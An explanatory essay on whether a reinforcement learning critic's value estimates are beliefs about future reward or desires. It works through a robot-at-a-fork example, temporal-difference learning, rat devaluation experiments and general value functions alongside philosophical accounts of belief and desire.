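# Whether a learned value function values reward or only predicts it

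## Reward, return and what a critic learns

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a game-playing program or a robot learns by trial and error which actions bring in more of a numerical signal called reward. Many of these agents contain a critic, a component that learns to estimate how much reward is still to come. Engineers call this estimate a "value". They train it as a forecast, correcting it when events turn out differently, but many agents also use it to choose their actions. This double use makes the estimate hard to classify. It may be a belief about future reward, which can be right or wrong and does not motivate action by itself, or it may be a desire for reward. It may also be a desire for the things the critic scores highly, such as a place on a map or a position in chess, in which case reward explains how the scores came about but is not itself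 what the agent wants.

### A robot at a fork

A small example is enough to define the terms. A robot starts at a fork, S. If it turns left, it passes a bell at point L and then reaches a pad that gives a reward of 1. If it turns right, it passes a lamp at point R and then reaches a pad that gives a reward of 0.5. Nothing else on either route gives a reward. The run ends at the pad, and an engineer puts the robot back at S.

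A reward is the number that the agent's training process receives at each step and uses to change the agent. Here it is 0 on the step from the fork to the bell or the lamp, and 1 or 0.5 on the step onto the pad. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat the reward signal, which the designer picks, as defining the problem's goal. For chess, the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. They advise against rewarding subgoals like capturing pieces, because the agent might find a way to capture pieces but still lose the game. They also call maximising total reward the agent's "sole objective". That describes the problem the designer has set, but does not settle whether an agent trained on it comes to have that objective.

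A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state. Formally, it gives a probability to every action available in every state. "Always turn left" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at the fork".

The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less. If r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on, then

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

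where γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones. In tasks that never end, a discount below 1 also keeps the sum finite. Let the robot's discount be 0.9. Turning left brings 0 and then 1, a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Turning right brings 0 and then 0.5, a return of 0.45. The formula can also run one step at a time: the return now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. The learning rule below depends on that identity.

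A value function gives the expected return from following a given policy, which is the return averaged over any randomness in the policy and the world. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. The robot has no choices left once it reaches the bell or the lamp, so V(L) = 1 and V(R) = 0.5 under any policy, which gives Q(S, left) = 0.9 and Q(S, right) = 0.45. The value of the fork, V(S), depends on what the robot does there. It is 0.9 if the robot always goes left, 0.45 if it always goes right, and 0.675 if it tosses a coin.

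Value and reward therefore differ even here, since arriving at the bell gives no reward and yet the bell has a value of 1. Haas gives the example of coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Drinking it may be worthwhile in itself and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high expected value because it is a step toward drinking the coffee. Value can also be lower than reward. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent wanders at random over a grid and gets a reward of 10 for leaving one special square. The value of that square is only 8.8, because the agent then lands near the edge of the grid, where it gets a reward of −1 each time it bumps into the boundary.

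### Learning a forecast from the next forecast

Anyone who can see the whole layout can work out these values by hand. The agent usually cannot see it, and the critic has to estimate the values from experience. The commonest way of doing so is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate for a state as soon as the agent has left it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, r the reward it received on the way out, and s′ the state it has reached. The step size α sets how much of the discrepancy to correct at once. The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error, also called the temporal-difference error: the reward plus the discounted next estimate, minus the estimate the critic started with. A positive error means that things have turned out better than the forecast. (Neuroscientists have found a close match to this signal in the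 firing of dopamine neurons.)

Suppose the critic starts with every estimate at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the robot goes left three times.

| Trip left | Error on leaving S | V(S) afterwards | Error on leaving L | V(L) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The estimate at the bell rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, covering half the remaining distance to 1 on each trip. The fork's estimate, V(S), doesn't change on the first trip. The robot moves from one state with an estimate of 0 to another and gets no reward, so there is no error. V(S) first rises on the second trip, when the bell's estimate is 0.5. The reward's effect moves back along the route one state per trip. A Monte Carlo method instead waits until the run is over and moves V(S) towards the return that followed, which would have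 raised it to 0.45 after one trip.

Sutton and Barto describe the temporal-difference method as learning "a guess from a guess", but it is sound for a fixed policy. Its estimates converge to the true values on average if the step size is small and constant, and with probability 1 if the step size shrinks suitably. Most of the proofs cover only critics that keep a separate entry for every state, as the robot's does, though some extend to estimates that are weighted sums of features. There is no such general guarantee for a critic inside a large neural network.

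The everyday examples of temporal-difference learning are all forecasts. Haas borrows one from Sutton's early work. If Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and Tuesday's gives 60%, the method lowers Monday's figure without waiting for Saturday. Sutton and Barto's own example is a drive home. The driver leaves the office expecting a trip of 30 minutes, comes off the highway after 20 expecting another 15, gets stuck behind a truck, and arrives after 43. The "rewards" in this example are elapsed minutes. The driver isn't trying to accumulate minutes, but the learning rule still works, as it would on signals that have nothing to do with reward. Sutton and Barto note that if the aim were to shorten the trip, they would make the rewards the negative of the elapsed time. That change matters for control, but the method of prediction is the same either way.

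The critic learns the return of a particular policy, good or bad. For the robot that always turns right, the critic settles on V(R) = 0.5 and V(S) = 0.45, and from then on every prediction error is zero. The critic is perfectly accurate, but the robot collects only half the reward it could. The prediction errors don't reveal this shortfall because the update rule compares each prediction with what followed, not with what would have followed a left turn.

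### From forecast to choice

The simplest way for an agent to turn such forecasts into behaviour is to learn action values and take the action with the largest value. If Q(S, left) is 0.9 and Q(S, right) is 0.45, the robot goes left.

The robot has to learn those values first, and it may never do so if it starts choosing by them too early. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the robot goes right on its first two trips. Q(S, right) is then 0.1125 and Q(S, left) is still 0, so a robot that always picks the action with the higher estimate will keep going right forever. The usual remedy is to have the agent pick a random action a small fraction of the time.

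When an agent's choices depend on its estimates, those estimates may forecast the return of a policy other than the one it follows. Suppose a corridor is one step before the fork and the robot tosses a coin at S. A method called Sarsa updates the corridor's value using the action the robot actually takes next, so its estimate hovers around 0.9 × 0.675, or about 0.61. Q-learning, a related method, uses the largest action value available at the next state. Its estimate approaches 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the return of a robot that always turns left, even though the data came from a robot tossing a coin. Sutton and Barto compare the two methods on a grid with a cliff along one side, where each step gives a reward of −1 and stepping over the edge gives −100. Both agents chose actions at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning learned the values of the shortest path, right along the edge, and its agent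 sometimes fell off. Sarsa's estimates reflected the random steps, and its agent learned a longer, safer path and collected more reward during training. The claim that a critic predicts reward therefore needs to specify the policy, which for Q-learning may be one the agent never follows.

In actor–critic methods, the actor picks actions using its own parameters, and the critic's prediction error trains it. An action becomes more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one. If the coin-tossing robot has an accurate critic, with V(S) at 0.675, a left turn takes it to the bell and produces an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0.675 = 0.225. A right turn produces 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.675 = −0.225. The actor shifts towards the left, and the critic's estimate for the fork then rises towards 0.9. Neither turn gives a reward, so the change in predicted value trains the actor instead. This is why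 critics are useful where rewards come late.

One of the two estimates in that error, V(S), is the same whichever way the robot turns. Sutton and Barto show that subtracting such a quantity leaves the average update to the actor unchanged but can greatly reduce the noise. The actor learns which way to turn from the other estimate, the one for the bell or the lamp. Sutton and Barto reserve the word "critic" for a value function that supplies this second kind of estimate, although looser usage covers any learned component that estimates a value function. Reinforcement learning can also work without a value function. Evolutionary methods, for example, run many fixed policies and keep the ones that collect the most reward, without estimating values.

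All the agents so far that use values are model-free: they choose from stored estimates, or from a policy that those estimates have trained. A model-based agent uses a model of the world to work out the consequences of its choices. Here, the model is a record of where each turn leads and how much reward each pad gives. Suppose the robot's values have settled, and the engineer then cuts the left pad's reward to 0.2 and sets the robot down at the bell, from which it rolls onto the pad once. A model-based robot records the new reward. Back at the fork, it computes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for left against 0.45 for right, and immediately turns right. In the model-free robot, that one run lowers V(L) from 1 to 0.6, but Q(S, left) is still 0.9 because the robot has not turned left at the fork since the change. It goes left three more times, lowering Q(S, left) to 0.72, then 0.54, then 0.405, before it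 turns right. A stored estimate like this, which changes only when the agent goes through the relevant steps again, is called a cached value.

### Rewards first, choices by value

Sutton and Barto write in their first chapter: "Rewards are in a sense primary, whereas values, as predictions of rewards, are secondary." Values exist only because rewards do, they say, and an agent estimates them only to get more reward. That sounds like the belief reading, but they add that values matter most in making decisions: "We seek actions that bring about states of highest value, not highest reward". In their later chapter on psychology, they write that such an agent's most basic motive is to obtain as much reward as possible, and that "a more proximal motive" is to climb its value function. For agents that select actions this way, they write, value functions are the main driving force behind the direction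 of behaviour. The textbook therefore describes the same quantity as both a prediction and a motive.

A value can be both a forecast and a guide to action, but only the forecast needs the right amount. To guide action, the values just need to be in the right order. Adding 10 to both of the robot's action values would make them 10.9 and 10.45, which are absurd forecasts of a payment that never exceeds 1, but the robot would still turn left. (If learning continued, the learning rule would pull both values back down.) In a related exercise, Sutton and Barto ask the reader to prove that adding a constant to every reward in a task without end raises all the values by the same amount, so their relative standing doesn't change.

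Philosophers who use the reinforcement learning framework tend to treat reward as what the agent wants and the value function as a prediction of it. For Haas, reward is the intrinsic desirability of a state, and the agent keeps revising expected value as it learns where to find reward. Sripada is more explicit in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. He holds that the reward function captures the agent's "aims", the things it seeks for their own sake, and that value representations are predictions of future cumulative reward. He compares the agent to a reasoner who updates probabilities on evidence. Value representations and policies correspond to the reasoner's degrees of belief, because learning modifies them. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy, which learning serves and cannot revise.

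The parallel describes the training process well, but it less clearly describes the trained robot. When a model-free robot chooses, it compares 0.9 with 0.45 and turns left, and the comparison uses no representation of the pad or its reward. If the engineer froze the two numbers and disconnected both pads, the robot would keep turning left. One can say that it still aims at reward and now has a false belief about where to find it, or that it aims to go left and reward only explains how it acquired that aim. Sripada's mapping favours the first description because it assigns the aims to the reward function from the start.

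## How to tell a belief from a desire

The robot with the frozen estimates may have a false belief about reward, or it may just want to go left. Which is true depends on how beliefs differ from desires. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of the difference, and psychologists have turned one into an experiment on rats that works equally well on robots.

### The shopper and the detective

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. By the end, the list and the record may have the same words on them. But suppose one of them has "butter" on it and the man has bought margarine. If it is the shopping list, he made the mistake in the shop, and crossing out "butter" won't correct it. If it is the detective's record, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should cross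 out "butter".

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, but when a desire and the world disagree, the world has to change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups expecting with believing and suspecting, and hoping and wishing with desiring.

By this standard, a critic's estimate starts out as a record. When the robot first moves from the bell to the pad, it gets a reward of 1 where the critic had predicted 0, and the learning rule raises the prediction rather than changing the pad. But the robot then uses the prediction to choose its actions, like a shopper who buys whatever is in the detective's notes from last week. You can't tell from the words alone whether those notes are a record or a shopping list.

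In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tried to replace Anscombe's picture with a description of how beliefs and desires behave. On his account, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that p is false, whereas a desire that p tends to endure and disposes the person to bring p about. Someone who believes the kettle is on stops believing it when they see that it is off, but someone who wants it on still wants that and goes to switch it on.

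The words "tends to" in Smith's definition are ambiguous. Amartya Sen described women who were fairly content with poor health because they knew they had less access to care than men did. If they stopped wanting care once they saw they wouldn't get it, their desire behaved the way Smith thinks beliefs behave. And plenty of beliefs survive any amount of contrary evidence. So if "tends to" means "usually does", whether a state is a belief depends partly on how stubborn or resigned people happen to be. If it means "does, when the state is working as it should", the definition contains a norm. Gregory (2012) argues in *Changing direction on direction of fit* that direction of fit has to be understood in normative terms, and that an alternative analysis by Lloyd Humberstone has a problem similar to Smith's.

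Hope is also hard to classify. A traveller who learns that her train has left stops hoping to catch it, so on Smith's account hope looks like a belief, although most people would class it with desire. States about the future are hard to classify too, and a critic's estimates are all about the future. Suppose one person predicts snow on Saturday, another wants it, and it rains. Neither state matches the world, and it is too late to change that. To tell the two people apart, one has to look at what else their states led them to do. The forecaster may revise her methods, while the person who wanted snow may already have booked a train to the mountains.

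### Radioman

Many philosophers identify a belief or a desire by its functional role, meaning what typically produces it and what it does in combination with the agent's other states. Perception and inference produce beliefs, and beliefs combine with desires to produce action. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, give a version that suits computational models, in which belief-like representations define which states of the world are most probable and desire-like ones define which are most valuable. A mental state plays the belief role when it is meant to match the world and is revised when it doesn't, and the desire role when the agent acts to make the world match it.

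Beliefs and desires are hard to infer from behaviour because they produce it together. *How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett, 1991) points out that what an animal does shows what it wants only if we know what it thinks, and shows what it thinks only if we know what it wants. The robot's left turn fits a desire for the larger reward and a true belief about where it is. It fits equally well a desire for the smaller reward and a false belief that the smaller reward is on the left, or a liking for bells. Watching more left turns won't distinguish these explanations. To do that, someone has to change either the belief or the desire while holding the other fixed.

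The action theory, the simplest functional theory of desire, leaves out most of this. It holds that to desire something is just to be disposed to bring it about. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, calls this theory commonplace and cites Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". If the action theory is right, the robot at the fork has a desire simply because it is disposed to go left.

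In 1993 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man, now known as Radioman, who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it, isn't hoping to hear anything, and can give no reason for doing it. Quinn argued that Radioman doesn't seem to want the radios on, although the action theory implies that he does. If Quinn is right, a state can reliably drive action without being a desire.

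A defender of the action theory can insist that Radioman does want the radios on, but that his desire is pointless and gives him no reason to act. People do have cravings they see nothing good in. The disagreement is over whether a desire only has to cause an action or also has to make the action appear worthwhile to the agent. The frozen robot easily meets the causal standard. For the stricter standard, it matters that the robot ranks its options, which Radioman doesn't do. It turns left because 0.9 is more than 0.45, and this ranking may be the nearest thing a robot has to seeing something good in going left. The word "value" is no evidence of this, because the robot would behave in exactly the same way if the engineer relabelled the two numbers "push".

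Some philosophers ask for more than a ranking. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, an unsigned set of teaching slides, summarises a 2024 argument by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who takes Radioman to show that human desires have a much richer role than combining with beliefs to cause action. According to the slides, Butlin adds two conditions. The agent must select its actions by practical reasoning, which can succeed or fail at finding what serves its objectives. It must also acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them cohere, such as having a common reward signal behind all of them. A robot that is still learning meets a thin version of the coherence condition, because one reward signal adjusts all its estimates. The frozen robot no longer does. The slides leave open whether such conditions are necessary for desire or only typical of the human kind. (Theories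 that define desire by reward learning avoid Radioman by another route, since on them too a bare disposition to act isn't enough.)

### Wanting the bell for the sake of the pad

Even if the robot's estimate is a desire, it may not be a desire for reward. Pober uses the familiar distinction between intrinsic desires, for things wanted for their own sake, and instrumental desires, for things wanted because they lead to something else. The desire to drink coffee is usually intrinsic, and the desire to grind the beans is instrumental. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, whose theory Pober sets out to revise, think that instrumental desires merely express intrinsic desires combined with beliefs. If so, an instrumental desire should disappear along with the belief that supports it, as when someone learns that the coffee machine is broken and stops wanting to grind beans.

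The bell scores 1 only because the pad follows it, so the robot's estimate for the bell looks instrumental. But an internal state that began as instrumental may not behave like an instrumental desire now. For example, people who saved for decades to retire comfortably sometimes can't stop saving after they retire.

Decision theory puts a number on how much someone wants an act for the sake of what it may bring. Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), defined the desirability of an act as the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act:

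des(A) = P(O₁ | A) × des(O₁) + P(O₂ | A) × des(O₂) + …

Suppose the floor to the left of the fork becomes slippery, and a left turn now takes the robot to the bell 80% of the time and to a dead end with no reward the other 20%. Ignoring discounting, the desirability of a left turn is now 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

An expected return, such as the action value Q(S, left), is also a probability-weighted average over possible outcomes, but of discounted reward instead of worth. At a discount of 0.9, Q(S, left) is 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72. The probabilities are a forecast, which observations of the floor could show to be wrong. The rewards of 1 and 0 set what the outcomes are worth, and no fact about the floor could show that the pad should have had a different reward. A value estimate therefore contains a belief-like part and a desire-like part even before the robot uses it.

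A value estimate is an average weighted by probability, but that form alone doesn't make it a desire. Expected rainfall has the same form, and a forecaster can calculate it without caring whether it rains. The average measures desirability only if the quantity being averaged measures worth to the agent, and whether reward does so is the point in dispute.

Someone who chooses by Jeffrey's formula can store the probability and desirability of each outcome separately and recalculate the average when either changes. A stored action value is only the average. An action value of 0.72 could come from a slippery route to a pad with a reward of 1, or from a safe route to a pad with a reward of 0.8. If the floor dries out or the pad loses its charge, the number alone doesn't show which part needs to change.

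### Spoiling the food

*The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), by Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, sets two criteria for explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. The action must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome (the belief criterion) and on its wanting that outcome (the desire criterion). *Actions and Habits* (2018), a later chapter on the same approach, describes how to test both together. The experimenter changes only what the outcome is worth to the animal and sees whether the action changes. Any change must come about through the link between action and outcome, since an animal could also press a lever less because the lever itself had become unpleasant.

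In the central study, *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated strictly within each session. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. A standard way to do this is to make animals ill after they eat the food. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. In both experiments, the rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than the control group.

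The control group rules out the explanation that a rat with a recent food aversion does less of everything. Withholding the food during the test kept the rats from learning from scratch that pressing now led to something nasty. To press less, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. A further test, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the control group's aversion was about as strong as the experimental group's. Rats that behave like this meet the desire criterion, and psychologists call their behaviour goal-directed.

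Long training can remove the effect. In an experiment that Adams published in 1982, rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after the food lost its appeal, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing as before, even though they no longer wanted the food. Psychologists call this continued pressing a habit.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) review such experiments in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* and show that sensitivity to a change in the food's value depends on more than the amount of training. Rats that learn to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another remain sensitive even after extensive training. Going to the food tray, which comes right before eating, also seems to remain sensitive, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues reproduce, the effect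 was significant only when the data from three groups of rats were pooled.

A rat can fail the test even when it is acting on a desire. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes rats that learn to work for sugar solution while hungry and are then made thirsty. Their behaviour changes only if they have previously had a chance to consume the solution and food pellets while thirsty, apparently because they have to find out what the solution is worth in that state. An experimenter who hadn't given them that chance might see no change and wrongly conclude that they weren't acting on a desire. A failed test is therefore informative only if the agent has had a chance to learn the outcome's new worth.

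Heyes and Dickinson were answering the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff, who doubted that any one experiment could settle whether an animal has beliefs and desires. Heyes and Dickinson agreed that there are no crucial tests, but argued that somebody has to specify when an explanation by belief and desire would be unacceptable, because otherwise it would apply even to sunflowers turning to the light.

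Their best example of behaviour that fails is a pigeon pecking at a small visual signal that has reliably come before food. The experimenters then make each peck cancel the food. As the pigeon pecks, the signal stops predicting food, and the pecking dies out. Once the pigeon stops, the signal comes before food again, and the pecking resumes. One pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Allen and Bekoff had suggested that an animal in this position might still believe that its response works. In an experiment by Hershberger, for instance, chicks that kept approaching a food bowl still got the food around 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain the belief. But the pigeon resumes pecking after a run of trials in which not pecking has brought it food. If it were acting on a belief about what pecking does, that run should have discouraged it from pecking.

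### Why a stored estimate fails

Daw and colleagues use reinforcement learning to explain why the same rat can act on a goal early in training and from habit later. They propose that the brain has two controllers that estimate the same quantity in different ways. A model-based planner, which they associate with the prefrontal cortex, searches ahead. The other controller, which they associate with the dorsolateral striatum, a region deeper in the brain, relies on cached values, as the model-free robot does. They describe cached values as "divorced from the outcomes themselves". A cached value for pressing the lever holds no information about which food comes out, so an aversion to that food does not by itself change the value.

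In the model, whichever controller is less uncertain about an action supplies its value. Each new experience changes all the planner's estimates, so the planner is more reliable when data are scarce. The cache learns more slowly because it passes information back one state at a time, but reading out a stored number adds no error, whereas each extra step of search does. In simulations with one lever and one food, the cache took over the lever press after enough training, while the planner kept control of going to the food tray, which needs less search. With two actions and two foods, there was less experience of each, and the planner kept control of the lever as well. The animal data show the same pattern, although Daw and colleagues say they sought a qualitative match, not a close numerical fit. Lesion studies give separate support. Damage to dopamine input to the dorsolateral striatum leaves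 overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation, and damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive.

The same test works at the fork. The engineer sets the left pad's reward to 0 and places the robot directly on that pad, so it learns the new reward without passing the fork or the bell. Back at the fork, the model-free robot still has Q(S, left) = 0.9 and turns left. A planner recomputes the value of going left as 0.9 × 0 = 0 and turns right.

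A planner would do so only if its search reached the thing that changed. Daw and colleagues note that search programs commonly look only part of the way ahead and use cached values for the rest. A robot that looked one step ahead, as far as the bell, and then used its stored V(L) of 1 would compute 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and turn left, like the model-free robot.

The model-free robot turns left even though it has already been on the pad, which makes the turn hard to read as the act of an agent that wants reward and has an out-of-date belief about where to find it. Daw and colleagues point out that a caching system can learn, by experiencing the outcome, that the state it ends in is now worth less. The robot could then have a 0 stored for the pad and a 0.9 stored for the turn that leads there until it next travels the route. A person who learned that a shop had closed down would lose interest in walking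 there without making the trip a few times first. Cached values respond only to experience, whereas beliefs also respond to inference. So failing the test counts against calling the estimate a desire for the pad's reward, and somewhat against calling it an ordinary belief.

Daw and colleagues argue that both controllers are "pursuing identical rational ends" and that the cache is an approximation that saves computation. That is plausible as a claim about what the two systems are for, since both approximate the same optimal choice, but it doesn't follow that the end plays a part in each choice the cache makes. Butlin (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, but he reserves "action for reasons" for those that search forward with a model of their environment.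 Animals may not divide neatly into planners and caches. A cue that signals salt can become attractive to a rat as soon as its body lacks salt, which researchers explain by incentive salience, the motivational pull of a cue.

### Four tests

These arguments and experiments yield four tests for any learned estimate.

One way to tell a belief from a desire is to ask what counts as an error in it and how the error is corrected. A critic's error is its prediction error, which the learning rule reduces by changing the estimate, as it would if the estimate were a belief. But an instrumental desire also changes when the belief supporting it turns out to be false, so this is stronger evidence that the estimate isn't an intrinsic desire than that it isn't an instrumental one.

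One test is whether raising the estimate for an option makes the agent choose it more. If the engineer changes Q(S, right) from 0.45 to 1, the robot turns right, so the estimate passes. If an estimate made no difference to any choice, there would be no reason to call it a desire. Passing is weaker evidence that an estimate is a desire, because a belief that turning right brings more reward would have the same effect in an agent that wanted reward.

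In a devaluation test, the experimenter changes an outcome's worth without the agent taking the action that produces it, then checks whether the agent changes that action at once. The model-free robot fails and the full planner passes. The agent must have had a chance to discover the new worth, and the experimenter has to look at its first choices afterwards, before it can relearn the route.

One test is whether the agent follows its estimate or the reward when the two differ. Suppose the engineer writes a false value of 2 into Q(S, right), while the right pad still pays 0.5 and the left pad pays 1. With a step size of 0.5, the robot turns right twice as the estimate falls to 1.225 and then to 0.8375, and on the third trip it goes left again. Following a false estimate until learning corrects it is compatible with wanting the reward, since a person with a false belief about which restaurant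 is better would also go to the wrong one for a while and still want good food. The test is more informative when the agent already has information that its estimate is wrong and could act on either the estimate or that information.

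## Predictions an agent learns without pursuing them

Engineers correct a critic's estimate in the way one corrects a forecast, which suggests a short argument that the estimate is a belief and nothing more:

1. Training changes the estimate only to make it more accurate.
2. A state that has to be accurate in this way is a belief.
3. Believing that reward is coming is not the same as wanting it.

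If all three premises hold, a critic only predicts reward, as a meteorologist predicts rain, and the agent's motivation must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the actor. The best evidence for this argument comes from agents that learn thousands of predictions about quantities they never try to raise or lower, using the same mathematical form as a critic's predictions. However, each premise needs some revision, which weakens the conclusion.

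### What the learning rule corrects

The premise about accuracy is slightly wrong. An accurate V(S) would match the return that follows the fork, but temporal-difference learning adjusts V(S) partly towards the critic's estimate for the next state. When that estimate is wrong, V(S) moves towards a wrong value. On the robot's second trip to the left, V(S) moved towards 0.45 because the critic's estimate for the bell was still 0.5. The true value of the fork for a robot that always goes left is 0.9.

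If the critic keeps a separate entry for every state, more experience removes the problem. Otherwise it can be permanent. Suppose the robot's sensors can't tell the bell from the lamp, so that one number has to serve for both, and the robot tosses a coin at the fork. That number settles around 0.75. The errors of +0.25 on the left and −0.25 on the right cancel out, so learning makes no further progress on average, yet the forecast is wrong on every trip. (The fork's own estimate settles at 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which is exactly right for a robot that tosses a coin.)

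*Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) draws the same distinction for the method it ran on a robot. The method reduces the projected Bellman error, which measures how far successive estimates disagree, leaving out any disagreement that the critic's features can't express. Under common assumptions, learning brings this error to zero. The method does not minimise the error against actual returns, and for most questions that error never reaches zero. When the critic uses one number for both the bell and the lamp, the projected error is 0, while the average squared error against actual returns at those two places is 0.0625.

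The critic is trained to match the rewards it observes and its own later estimates, which usually makes its estimates accurate but doesn't guarantee it. Learning partly from its own estimates is not a reason to call them desires, because people also revise beliefs to fit other beliefs. A forecaster, for example, may use Tuesday's forecast for Saturday to correct Monday's before anyone knows whether it will rain.

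A harder complication is that the critic predicts the agent's own behavior. A V(S) of 0.675 is correct only if the robot chooses its action by tossing a coin. Someone who says "I'll be in the office on Monday" may be making a prediction based on a rota or stating a decision. If she has decided to go but stays at home, the mistake may be in her action rather than her statement.

While the robot's policy stays fixed, its critic only forecasts the return, like someone reading the rota. In an actor–critic agent that is still learning, the policy changes in response to the forecast, but those changes don't make the forecast come true. As the coin-tossing robot learns to favour the left, its average return rises above the forecast of 0.675, and the critic has to raise its forecast to match. A person with an intention, by contrast, tries to do what she said she would.

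An agent that acts on its predictions can still help make them true. If the robot happens to try right first and always picks the higher estimate, it never turns left, so its estimate for going right becomes perfectly accurate while it learns nothing about going left. Accuracy can therefore be partly a result of the agent's choices, and it can't be the only thing worth knowing about an estimate.

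### A value function for any question

Nothing in the learning rule requires the predicted signal to be reward, as the driver's forecast of minutes already showed. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, turned this into a definition. An ordinary value function depends on the policy and also, less visibly, on the reward and on when the task ends. They made all of these explicit inputs:

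q(s, a; π, γ, r, z) = E[G], starting in state s with action a, then following π and stopping according to γ

G = r(S₁) + r(S₂) + … + r(S_T) + z(S_T)

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are the states that follow, S_T is the one in which the count stops, and E means the average over whatever is random. This is a general value function. Sutton and colleagues call its four inputs "question functions", because together they fix what the number is about:

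- π, the policy, fixes the behaviour that the question assumes. The agent need not be behaving that way at the time.
- γ, the termination function, gives the probability of carrying on after arriving in each state. A constant discount of 0.9 is the special case in which there is a one-in-ten chance of stopping at every step, so the robot's left turn still comes to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- r, the pseudo-reward, is the quantity to add up along the way. It can be any signal the agent receives.
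- z, the terminal pseudo-reward, is an amount to add once at the end.

The stopping is also only "pseudo", because the count can end without anything happening in the world. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, a racer's spouse may care only about when the racer gets home for dinner, not when the race ends, and can set γ accordingly.

The main example is a game. The designer's reward is +1 for winning and −1 for losing, but one can also ask how many more moves the game will last. The table shows both questions in the same form, alongside a question about a robot.

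| | Will I win? | How many more moves? | How long until the robot meets an obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | The player's usual way of playing | The player's usual way of playing | Always drive forward |
| γ | 1 during the game, 0 at the end | 1 during the game, 0 at the end | 1 until the front sensor passes a threshold, then 0 |
| r | 0 | 1 for each move | 1 for each time step |
| z | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 0 | 0 |

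Suppose that from some position the game lasts 10 more moves half the time and 30 more the other half. The expected number of remaining moves is 20 whether an agent wants a short game, wants a long one, or has no preference because it cares only about winning.

*General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) uses general value functions to forecast how long equipment has left before it fails. Its definition requires only a process that moves from state to state and a signal to add up. It doesn't require an agent, actions, a reward in the reinforcement learning sense or a notion of a best policy. If the signal is a reward, the result is the ordinary value function. The failure forecast has the same form as a critic's forecast of reward, although the people who want the forecast hope to prevent the failure.

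Sutton and colleagues claim that such a function has truth conditions. The four question functions define an exact number for every state and action, and an agent's learned estimate is true, or in their preferred term accurate, to the extent that it matches that number. This standard holds even though they usually can't measure the match exactly. An estimate that a game will end in 20 moves can be mistaken, as one would expect of a belief, whereas a desire for the game to end soon can be satisfied or frustrated.

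Some researchers suggest that most or all knowledge has this form. In *Predictive Knowledge in Robots*, Rafiee (2018) treats knowing that a cup of coffee is hot as predicting that it will burn your hand if you touch it. Similarly, a robot can know how far away a wall is by predicting how many times its wheels will turn before it gets there. This view is attractive because the robot can check such knowledge against its own experience, without a human expert to maintain a database. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) raises the possibility that knowledge is nothing but prediction. On that view, "my keys are in my pocket" means I expect to feel them if I put my hand there.

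### Handing control to a demon

*Horde* consists of many small learners, which Sutton and colleagues call demons, and each learns the answer to one question. A prediction demon is given a policy, such as "always drive forward". A control demon's policy is to take whichever action its own estimate currently ranks highest. Sutton and colleagues compare prediction demons to declarative facts and say that control demons can represent how to achieve goals. A prediction demon can also learn about a control demon's policy, for instance by predicting whether the light sensor will read high after the robot follows a wall to its end.

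The difference between prediction demons and control demons is not quite the same as the difference between belief and desire, because a control demon's estimate is also a forecast that can be true or false. It forecasts what would happen under a policy that the estimate itself defines. The robot may or may not follow that policy.

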